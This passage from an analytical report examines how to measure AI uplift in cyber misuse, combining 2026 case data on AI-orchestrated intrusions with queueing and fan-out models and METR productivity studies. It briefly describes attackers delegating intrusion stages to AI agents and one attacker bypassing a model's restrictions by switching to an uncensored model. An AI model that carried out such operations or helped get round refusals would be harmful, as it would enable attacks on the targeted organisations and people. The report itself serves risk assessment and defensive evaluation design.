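| Hacktivist, 2026 | 1 | 42 tracked, at least 14 entered | About a month | — | — |
| AI companies, 2026 | — | About 30 | About four days | — | — |
| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | Several | About 50 | — | Took part in break-ins | — |
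| Ransomware | 1 | 1 entered | Under 10 hours | Set objectives, made main decisions | — |
| Credential theft, 2026 | — | — | Under six hours | — | — |
| French websites, 2026 | — | — | — | None during the intrusion | All of the intrusion |
| Dating apps, 2026 | — | At least 25,000 people | Two weeks observed | Live video calls | 2.36 million messages; share — |

Only the Mexican case has an entry in every column, and even that row has no count of failed attempts.

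### What most attackers use AI for

Anthropic says that its 2026 examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable or new.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and calculated a risk score from 0 to 100 for each account.

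Most of these people used AI to prepare for an operation. About 69% used it to develop tools, while only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it to move through a network after breaking in. A trial in which people ask a model for advice may represent preparation reasonably well. These figures are the best evidence against redesigning every misuse trial around campaigns.

About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so most of these people already had an agent, but many still used it mainly to write software. Giving trial participants an agent therefore does not ensure that they will delegate whole operations to it. A trial would have to measure how they used it, and perhaps train some of them to run several tasks at once.

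The espionage group was the exception. It received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The median was 16, and several low-risk accounts exceeded 30. Across the whole set, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in risk scores. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group was set apart by *orchestration*, meaning that it had built software that let the AI link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. A trial that counted techniques would have placed this group somewhere in the middle.

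That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a close reading of one case. The catalogue has no category for orchestration, so the study could not count how many of the other 831 accounts tried something similar and achieved little. The risk score also gives extra points for tools that can automate actions, so part of the result follows from how the score is defined.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more requests for help inside networks. Their data end in March 2026, before several of the campaigns in the table, so 6.5% may already be too low.

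A second broad source is the attackers' own computers, where coding assistants and similar tools often save a log of what the user typed. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses a large collection of these logs gathered by Talos, Cisco's security research group. Some attackers used AI to write malicious software, and others to look for vulnerabilities, sometimes to claim the rewards that companies pay for reporting them. A third group used it to scale up criminal campaigns. Because Talos gathered its logs independently of Anthropic, attackers' interest in scale is unlikely to result from how one company picks its case studies.

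The two companies seem to disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters. Biasini found that existing ability largely determined what attackers could do with AI. Novices produced working systems with limited functions, while experts built far more capable ones. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of the risk score.

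Part of the disagreement may arise because the Anthropic study is probably missing beginners who got nowhere. Every account in it had done enough to leave a detailed record, and the absence of those beginners would make skill look less important. If Biasini is right, a trial with only novices would badly underestimate how many operations a skilled person could run. Recruiting both novices and skilled people would be safer until someone settles the question.

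### What the reports cannot show

Investigators can study only the attackers they find, and they often find them by luck. *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l'IA trouver et exploiter* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Google's analysts discovered the fully automated system on a server its owners had left unprotected. The Talos logs also exist because, as Biasini puts it, "actors make mistakes".

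It is hard to know whether published cases overstate or understate how much a typical operator does. Running many operations at once may make an attacker easier to catch, and the espionage group was eventually detected because of its sustained activity, so published cases could overstate it. But an AI company can't see what attackers do after they move to another model. Biasini describes an attacker who abandoned a model with restrictions and completed the task on an uncensored one, so the first company's records would include only the abandoned attempt.

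Most of the reports omit failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Only the hacktivist and espionage cases include both the number of targets and some indication of how many attacks succeeded. The August 2025 extortion report includes a simulated summary of the attacker's work that mentions several "abandoned targets", but Anthropic does not say how many targets were actually abandoned. There could be a great many. After developers fixed two serious flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

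Leaving out failures can make AI look much more effective than it is. Suppose 100 operators each attack 20 organisations, with a 5% chance of success each time. On average, each operator gets into one. By luck alone, one or two operators will get into four or more. If those are the only operators who attract an investigation, the published success rate will be at least 20%, four times the true rate.

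Even a complete list of attempts would not show how many of them AI had caused. In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm done with AI beyond what would have been done without it, and looks for signs of it in the speed, scale and depth of each campaign. But it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. Its claim that these campaigns would once have needed teams of people is an expert judgement. So are Amazon's claim about the firewalls and Unit 42's claim about the two weeks.

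Those judgements may well be right, but they are least reliable for simple attacks repeated many times, which criminals were automating long before they had language models. The firewall attackers took advantage of weak security, and their total of 600 firewalls doesn't show how many they could have got into with ordinary scripts. If they could have got into 500, AI raised their total by a fifth, but if they could have managed only 20, AI multiplied it by thirty.

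## How can AI leave success on one task unchanged and still multiply operations?

AI can increase the number of successful operations without making any one of them more likely to succeed, if it reduces the time each attempt takes from the person in charge, who can then make more attempts. The firewall campaign may have worked this way. A trial that measures only success on a single task can therefore show no effect even when AI greatly increases the number of successful operations.

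### Successes per week

The expected number of successes in a period is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. An operator's working hours limit the number of attempts, because every operation takes some attention:

attempts = operator's hours ÷ attention time per operation

successes = attempts × chance of success

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on how people review AI output, uses the same constraint. The number of outputs times the review time per output can't exceed the reviewer time available.

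In a hypothetical example, an operation without AI takes eight hours of the operator's attention and succeeds 30% of the time. In a 40-hour week, the operator can make five attempts and expect 1.5 successes. With agents, an operation still takes eight hours from start to finish and still succeeds 30% of the time, but the operator spends only one hour on it. The operator can now make 40 attempts in the same week and expect 12 successes.

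Researchers who gave people one of these operations and recorded completion and elapsed time would find a 30% completion rate and an elapsed time of eight hours in both arms. They would report no effect, although AI had multiplied weekly output by eight.

Two ratios measure these effects separately. *Efficacy uplift* is an attempt's chance of success with AI divided by its chance without AI, and *volume uplift* is the number of attempts made with AI divided by the number made without it. Their product is the factor by which expected successes change, which in this case is 1 × 8 = 8.

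Researchers could detect part of this gain in a single-task trial by logging attention time. It would fall from eight hours to one, which suggests up to an eightfold volume uplift. But researchers could not tell from the log whether one person could keep eight operations going, or whether the success rate would drop.

Attention is also hard to log, because the time people spend intervening can leave out the time they spend monitoring. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) recorded how long people spent intervening while an agent used the web for them. The times were only 23.9 and 13.8 seconds, and the agents' own steps took up most of the session. But one version of the software required people to monitor the agent continuously, and someone who has to watch a screen isn't free to start another operation.

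### If agents need more supervision

The example assumes that one hour of attention is enough and that the operator loses nothing by supervising less. The table relaxes both assumptions.

| | Attention per operation | Chance of success | Attempts a week | Successes a week | Efficacy uplift | Volume uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 hours | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | — | — |
| With AI | 1 hour | 30% | 40 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
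| More attention needed | 2 hours | 30% | 20 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Lower success rate | 1 hour | 15% | 40 | 6 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Both | 2 hours | 15% | 20 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Break-even | 1 hour | 3.75% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 8 |

Doubling the attention or halving the success rate would still leave six successes a week, four times as many as without AI. Doing both would leave three, twice as many as without AI.

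If the success rate halved, a single-task trial would show that AI made people worse at the task, even though their weekly successes had quadrupled. Weekly successes would remain higher with AI than without it until the success rate fell to 3.75%. AI raises output as long as it reduces the attention each attempt requires by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of success.

Success rates would probably fall with less supervision. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of people who review AI output. In the model, when work piles up, a reviewer's best response is to check less of it, because time spent on one item delays all the others.

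An attacker might deliberately accept a lower success rate in order to make more attempts. If halving the attention given to each attempt from an hour to half an hour reduced the success rate from 30% to 20%, an attacker with 40 hours would make 80 attempts instead of 40 and succeed 16 times instead of 12. That choice makes sense only when failed attempts do the attacker little harm.

Attention time also has to include fixing mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo count both the time a person spends reviewing the AI's work and the time spent later correcting errors the review missed. If an operator spends 30 minutes on each operation, but one in ten goes wrong and takes another five hours to repair, the average is one hour, as in the example. In a single-task trial, about nine participants in ten would log 30 minutes, so researchers who used the median would predict 80 operations a week, twice the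 true number.

### How many agents can one person run?

Robotics researchers have asked how many robots one person can direct. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number *fan-out*. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and on interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again:

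fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In the example, an agent works alone for seven of its eight hours and needs the operator for one. Fan-out is therefore 7 ÷ 1 + 1 = 8, because seven operations can run unattended while the operator deals with the eighth.

Fan-out, the number of operations one operator can run at once, can fall without reducing throughput. If the agents finished in four hours and still needed one hour of attention, fan-out would fall to four, but the operator would still complete 40 operations a week because each would finish sooner.

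The number of targets also limits how many robots a person can use. Olsen and Goodrich point out that someone with two targets can use at most two robots, however many they could control. They call this *task saturation*, and it is present from the start in a single-task trial because there is only one task to work on.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea by having people search mazes with up to 18 simulated robots. People kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots moved in a straight line until they hit something. When the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles, people kept 5.1 active, and 9.1 if the maze had fewer obstacles. A person's fan-out can therefore be very different on an easier task, even with the same robots.

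Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by timing how long a robot left alone kept making progress. This overestimated neglect time, because people stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot. Researchers could make the same mistake by using an agent's unattended running time on a benchmark to estimate neglect time. Some paid volunteers also made little effort, and fan-out was much higher when participants raced for cash prizes.

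Attention per robot also seems to rise with the number of robots. When Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot to a fifth of its top speed, people kept an average of 4.4 robots active instead of 1.6. The estimated effort per robot rose by about 40%, which is consistent with people spending extra time monitoring robots and switching between them. In the example, the same increase would raise attention to 1.4 hours per operation and allow time for about 29 attempts and 8.6 successes a week.

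### Agents that have to wait

The original formula assumes that a person responds as soon as a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time it spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Including the time drones spent waiting for attention reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting happened because people had not noticed that a drone needed them. The reduction was still 36% when the software acted by itself unless someone vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

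If each operation in the example waited an hour for attention, fan-out would fall to 7 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 4.5. The effect on throughput depends on the cause of the delay. If the operator is idle and hasn't noticed that an operation needs attention, the operator loses an hour of working time per operation, and weekly output falls to 20 operations. If the operator is busy with another agent, the operator loses no working time, and starting a ninth operation would keep output at 40. Waiting is more serious for a drone, which may fly into danger, than for an agent that pauses.

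The espionage campaign's estimated 20 to 26 minutes of AI work per operator minute would give a fan-out of 21 to 27. If the drone study's reductions carried over, fan-out would be about 7 to 17. The lower range extrapolates from a small laboratory study to a very different activity. The best records of how many agents people actually run come from programmers.

An operator also can't plan to be busy every minute. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the average wait for the operator's attention is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of available attention in use. That factor is 1 when the operator is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, and grows without limit as ρ approaches 100%. The 40 operations in the example fill the whole week, so they are possible only if requests for attention arrive in a convenient order. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed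 significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the operator would attempt 28 operations and succeed in 8.4 on average.

Delays are longer when some operations take much more of the operator's time than others. An operator who usually spends 30 minutes on an operation but occasionally spends five and a half hours can have the same average as one who always spends an hour. In the model, the first operator's agents wait more than three times as long as the second's.

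Better coordination can reduce some of the waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent can ask a question, search for the answer itself or work on another part of its task. Asking early may save time because the agent can keep working until the person replies, but the question may delay another agent. Across 864 simulated cases, the paper's method reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The paper also proves that a rule that considers each task separately can't always make the best choice. Testing one agent at a time therefore won't show how long agents will wait when several share one person.

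### Measuring concurrency

A result from the study of queues offers a simple way to calculate concurrency. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. For an operator, this means:

concurrency = operations started per hour × average elapsed time in hours

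Starting one operation an hour, with each lasting eight hours, gives a concurrency of eight once the first operations have had time to finish.

The proof starts with the total hours that all the operations spend running. Dividing that total by the length of the period gives the average number running at once, and dividing it by the number of operations gives the average elapsed time. The average number running at once therefore equals the number of operations per unit of time multiplied by their average elapsed time. This result doesn't depend on the order of the operations or on a steady pace. Any two of the three quantities give the third, so researchers who have start and end times can calculate concurrency without watching the operator.

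Accounts of real attacks also leave out how long each operation lasted, which is needed to calculate from Little's law how many ran at once. The attacker who targeted AI companies started seven or eight operations a day. On average, seven or eight ran at once if each lasted a full day, but only 0.3 if each lasted an hour, in which case the attacker could have handled them one at a time.

Little proves that the law is exact over a limited period, provided that researchers count only the time within it. Short trials can still mislead. If the operator in the example gives each operation its hour of attention at the start and then leaves it to an agent, eight operations start in an eight-hour day but only the first finishes. An operator without AI also finishes one, so researchers who counted completed operations after a day would see no difference, even if participants could start as many as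 they liked. If the agents kept working overnight, the totals at the end of the fifth day would be 33 with AI and 5 without.

### The step that stays manual

Amdahl (1967) made an argument about computers that also applies to operators. Adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, so the parts that must run in sequence limit the total gain. In what later became known as Amdahl's law:

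gain = 1 ÷ (m + (1 − m) ÷ s)

For an operator, m is the share of the original attention time that stays manual, and s is the factor by which AI reduces the attention needed for the rest of the work. In the example, one hour in eight stays manual and the agents take over the rest completely, so m is 1/8 and the gain is eight. Better agents can't raise the gain unless they take over some of the manual hour.

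The size of the manual share depends on where researchers define the end of an operation. If each success created five more hours of work that only a person could do, such as making money from it, a 30% success rate would add an average of 1.5 hours per operation. AI would reduce the attention each operation needs from 9.5 hours to 2.5, multiplying output by 3.8 instead of eight. Researchers who left out this later work would overestimate the gain.

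*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work. In that model, human effort stays proportional to the size of the job as long as some decisions need a person, but better agents reduce the effort per unit of work. One reason is that they need fewer checks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%, a person would have to check the work every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the agent could go 223 steps between checks, so it could finish all 100 steps alone. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore free a lot of an operator's time.

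Agents can also work together on one operation, but the gains are smaller. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents coding projects with 20 parts. When 18 of the parts were independent, larger teams finished sooner, but the speedup was significantly smaller than the limit set by Amdahl's law. When 16 of the parts depended on one another, extra agents gave almost no benefit. Operations against separate targets usually have fewer dependencies, so an attacker with spare agents may gain more by adding targets than by adding agents to one target.

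Liang mentions Gustafson's law as a counterpoint to Amdahl's: people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job faster. This helps an operator most when the manual work is needed only once per campaign. Suppose the operator spends 45 minutes of the hour in the example writing reusable instructions. The first operation then takes an hour of attention and each later one takes 15 minutes. A 40-hour week allows 157 operations and about 47 successes, so a trial that logged attention only on the first operation would underestimate throughput by a factor of almost four.

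### When attention is no longer the limit

As attention time approaches zero, the number of attempts it allows grows without limit, and something else has to set the pace. One possibility is the number of agents the operator can run. Rearranging Little's law gives:

operations per week = concurrency × hours the agents run per week ÷ elapsed time

If each operation needed only six minutes of attention, an operator would have time for 400 in a 40-hour week. But if each one took an agent eight hours to complete, an operator with ten agents could finish only 50 a week by running them during working hours, or 210 by running them day and night. Letting the agents run unattended outside working hours would therefore increase output about fourfold, and the 210 operations would take only 21 hours of the operator's time.

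The agents' speed also becomes more important. Doubling it added nothing to weekly output while attention was the limit. With ten agents running day and night, doubling it would raise weekly output from 210 to 400, where attention would become the limit again.

Running more agents costs money, though RAND's retest suggests that short operations are cheap. Longer operations against defended targets could cost far more. Defenders, infrastructure and the difficulty of collecting payment may also stop an operator well before the agents reach capacity.

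Targets may run out first. If only 60 targets are worth attacking, an operator who can handle 210 a week will reach them all within days. At a 30% success rate, one attempt on each would produce 18 successes. After that, extra capacity only allows repeat attempts on the same targets. AI can then increase the total mainly by raising the success rate, which single-task trials do measure.

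## What have workplace studies learned about measuring people who run several agents?

Many programmers now run several AI agents at once at work, so researchers can study the productivity gain without asking anyone to attempt something harmful. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do and how much they speed people up. Its studies suggest that timing one task at a time stops working once people leave agents running in the background. Counting what people produce includes the background work, but it can greatly exaggerate what AI adds, because some of the extra output is worth little.

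### Timing one task at a time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

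The trial randomised tasks rather than people, so each of the 16 programmers worked both with and without AI. This keeps differences between programmers from distorting the comparison, which helps in such a small sample. Becker and colleagues also had the programmers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. Other studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, but AI can raise both counts without getting more work done, for instance by writing wordier code or splitting one job into several changes.

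This design suited the tools of early 2025, which needed close supervision. METR asked programmers for tasks of no more than two hours and told them to split up longer ones, so the study included little work that someone could leave an agent to do for an afternoon.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI had probably started to speed programmers up by then, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

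The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

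A trial can miss most of AI's effect if programmers hold back even a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI would reduce the total time for all ten from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a reduction of 10%.

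Some participants also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. For example, a programmer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, 50 minutes on a second task while it runs, and 10 minutes checking the agent's work. The first task would take 20 minutes of attention time and 70 minutes of elapsed time. The elapsed times for the two tasks would add up to 120 minutes, although only 70 had passed. Attention time avoids this double counting, but few people could reconstruct it from memory after a day of switching between agents.

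Even with better timing, throughput would be hard to compare between conditions, because it depends on everything a person does in a day, and a programmer who works both with and without AI on the same day has only one daily total. One of the possible new designs METR lists would assign each person to use AI for every task or for none, though METR expects this would discourage even more of the people who rely on AI from taking part.

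### What transcripts can measure

If people won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long the same work would have taken them. METR tested this with 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, which seven of its technical staff had generated in January 2026. For each person and each day, a METR researcher calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

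To measure time spent with AI, the researcher divided the day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was working with several agents, and windows in which agents ran unattended did not count. The total is a rough measure of attention time because it is too high for someone who types one line and walks away, and too low for someone who watches an agent for half an hour without typing.

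The researcher had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. One AI model condensed each transcript, and a second estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts. These estimates excluded failed or abandoned work and the work of setting up agents. The researcher checked them against only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually too high.

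The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 once the researcher allowed for variation between days. The table gives each person's central estimate and the average number of main agents running while at least one was active.

| Staff member | Main agents running | Time savings factor | Hours a day with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| C | 1.40 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
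| D | 1.17 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

People who ran more agents generally had higher factors, with a correlation of about 0.95 across the six workers left after excluding the unusual one at the top. But people who ran more agents also tended to spend more hours with them, and may have been better at using them or had more suitable work. Staff member A ran 2.2 times as many agents as G and had a factor 5.5 times as high, so the number of agents is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

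Person A wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, which sometimes let agents run alone for one to three hours or more. In Person A's most extreme transcript, two typed messages produced work that the AI judge estimated would take 785 minutes by hand, a time savings factor of 196.

Part of the link with concurrency also comes from the method. If a person directs two agents in the same ten minutes, both pieces of work add to the estimated time without AI, but the ten minutes are counted only once in the time with AI. This is the right way to count if both pieces of work were worth doing, but the factor rises even if the second was worthless.

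A often had more than ten sessions open, but on average only 2.3 main agents were running, far below the fan-out of 7 to 17 estimated above for the espionage campaign. The 2.3 average leaves out the times when no agent was running. If A's agents had been active for half the day, the average over the whole day would have been about 1.2. This gap between open sessions and running agents is a reason for a trial not to count open sessions, but one person's habits at a research organisation don't show how many agents someone could run.

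METR's researcher calls the time savings factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made each person. People sometimes use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a check of eight code changes by one staff member, the person would not have done 3.5 of them without AI, and those made up about 47% of the estimated time. The staff also specialise, so they would probably have finished sooner by hand than the generic engineer whose time the AI judge estimated.

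The transcripts also leave out everything people do without Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall gain of 2.5 times. The gain estimated from transcripts is only a rough upper bound on the overall gain, because the person might gain even more from AI in work the transcripts missed.

The researcher concludes that future trials should let people work on several issues at once, or give them larger issues that several agents can work on together. According to the note, people in METR's first trial completed issues one at a time, but Becker and colleagues report that participants sometimes worked on several at once. Allowing this was not enough to detect a gain from concurrency, because the trial still measured the time each task took. Researchers would have to compare each person's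 total output with the total attention it required.

### Whether more output is worth more

A person's total output can still be misleading, because AI changes which jobs people choose to do. Economists call this problem task substitution. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day equally between the two, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

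There are at least three ways to describe the gain:

| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the old work? | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | 33% |
| How much more valuable is the day's output? | Depends on what the extra code is worth | Between 33% and 50% |
| How much faster is the new work? | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | 50% |

If the day's value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%. Under this formula, each extra code change adds less value than the one before if the number of documents stays the same.

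METR shows that the gain in value falls between the other two whenever people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. The differences between the three figures grow as AI's help becomes more uneven across tasks. If a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the gains become 67%, 124% and 200%. METR calls a job that people take on only because AI has cut the time it takes a "Cadillac task".

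The time savings factor from transcripts describes the new work, so it is a high-end estimate. A count of operations in a misuse trial could have the same bias. Someone with agents might pursue targets that weren't worth a day's effort before, and each would count as much as an important one.

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

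These answers are probably too high. Programmers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who know about that mistake, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the survey responded. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two, and judged that both had overstated the gain. The gap between the reported gains in speed and value is more believable than either gain, because someone who is too optimistic about AI is likely to inflate both.

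Company data raise the same question on a larger scale. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, where merging means adding a change to the project's shared code. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated what this implied for research. In Kwa's simplest model:

research uplift = (increase in code) ^ (share of time spent coding before AI)

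If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, around 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

The figure falls further if AI uses more code to do the same task. Using data from METR's first trial, Kwa roughly guesses that AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long. That reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Nate Rush, who worked on both METR trials, suggests that the increase in useful code may be closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 under Kwa's simplest formula. Under these assumptions, an eightfold rise in output could mean anything from 1.6 to 2.8 times as much research from each person. The true gain could be higher if AI also helps with the rest of the job.

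*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The pace of a whole company also depends on computing power, so it isn't the same quantity as Kwa's, but the estimate is another sign that producing eight times as much code doesn't speed up progress eightfold.

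### How far the extra work gets

This may be partly because extra work piles up before anyone can use it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose 30% and *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code) rose 23%. The number of issues resolved, meaning the finished code was in use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

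Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. In terms of Amdahl's law, review is the manual step that limits the gain. Firms chose when to adopt agents, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. Still, a researcher who counted only pull requests would have reported an increase roughly twice as large as the largest increase in finished work that the data allow.

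Whether counting only accepted changes solves the problem depends on who accepts them. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied what happened in June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 programmers who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

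Hua interprets this as evidence that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work. But the measure left little room for improvement. Even before Fable 5 came out, its future users were getting 93% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so the merge rate is a weak measure of quality.

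Hua also found that programmers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Merged pull requests are closer to a measure of throughput, but they have the same weakness, since a programmer can merge any number of trivial changes. Everyone in the study had a capable AI model throughout, so the results do not measure how much AI adds compared with working without it.

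*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) used a tougher test of quality. It randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent that could write text and choose or generate images. People working with AI produced 50% more ads per worker than human pairs. Independent raters preferred the text made with AI but gave higher marks to the human pairs' images.

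Ju and Aral then ran the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times. Better text made people more likely to click, while better images reduced the cost of each click. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the two kinds of team had similar results overall. In the terms of the previous section, volume uplift was 1.5 and efficacy uplift was close to 1, so judging the ads one at a time would have missed most of the benefit.

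That 1.5 is harder to interpret because the comparison group was pairs of people. If a pair made 20 ads, or ten per worker, one person with AI would make 15, which is still fewer than the pair's total. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much AI adds to one person's output.

Ads from people with AI were also more alike, and people who delegated more produced less varied work. When people make more attempts to raise the chance that one succeeds, similar attempts may be worth less than varied ones because they may all fail for the same reason.

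### How the outcome changes the answer

Some trials produce very different results on different measures. In AISI's *AI and the future of work*, 500 people recruited online did tasks based on common workplace activities, some with a language model from early 2025 and some without. Those with AI scored 25% more points and 61% more points per minute, but AISI found no significant difference in the time taken.

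These results are compatible. If scores rose by 25% and points per minute by 61%, the time taken must have fallen by about 22%, since 1.25 ÷ 1.61 is 0.78. That fall was too uncertain to be significant by itself, but it still contributed to the rise in points per minute. A reader who saw only the time result might conclude that AI had no effect on output per hour.

The effects also varied widely between the four tasks, which the averages don't show. On two tasks, AI improved quality by more than 20% but made no significant difference to points per minute. On a third, which involved explaining information to others, quality did not improve, but people finished in 42% less time and points per minute doubled. The fourth, a planning task, showed no significant gain on any measure. The result of a study using only one of these tasks would therefore have depended heavily on which task it used.

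AISI acknowledges another weakness of points per minute, which is that a score of 10 in five minutes counts the same as a score of 20 in ten. This can be badly misleading when work is useful only once it is complete. Ten half-translated leaflets would score as well as five finished ones, but the library could hand out only the finished ones.

Bono's trial of security analysts shows how much a throughput figure can depend on whether anyone checks the agent's work. The headline result, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, assumes that analysts look only at emails the agent has flagged. But in the trial, each analyst judged all 25 emails in a queue, and Bono calculated afterwards what would have happened if they had skipped the emails the agent didn't flag.

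Leaving those emails unreviewed accounted for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%. When analysts went through the whole queue, those with the agent took 11% less time per email than those without it, but the difference was not significant. The same experiment can therefore support a claim that AI made analysts over six times as productive or that it barely changed their speed, depending mostly on how much of the work they left to the agent.

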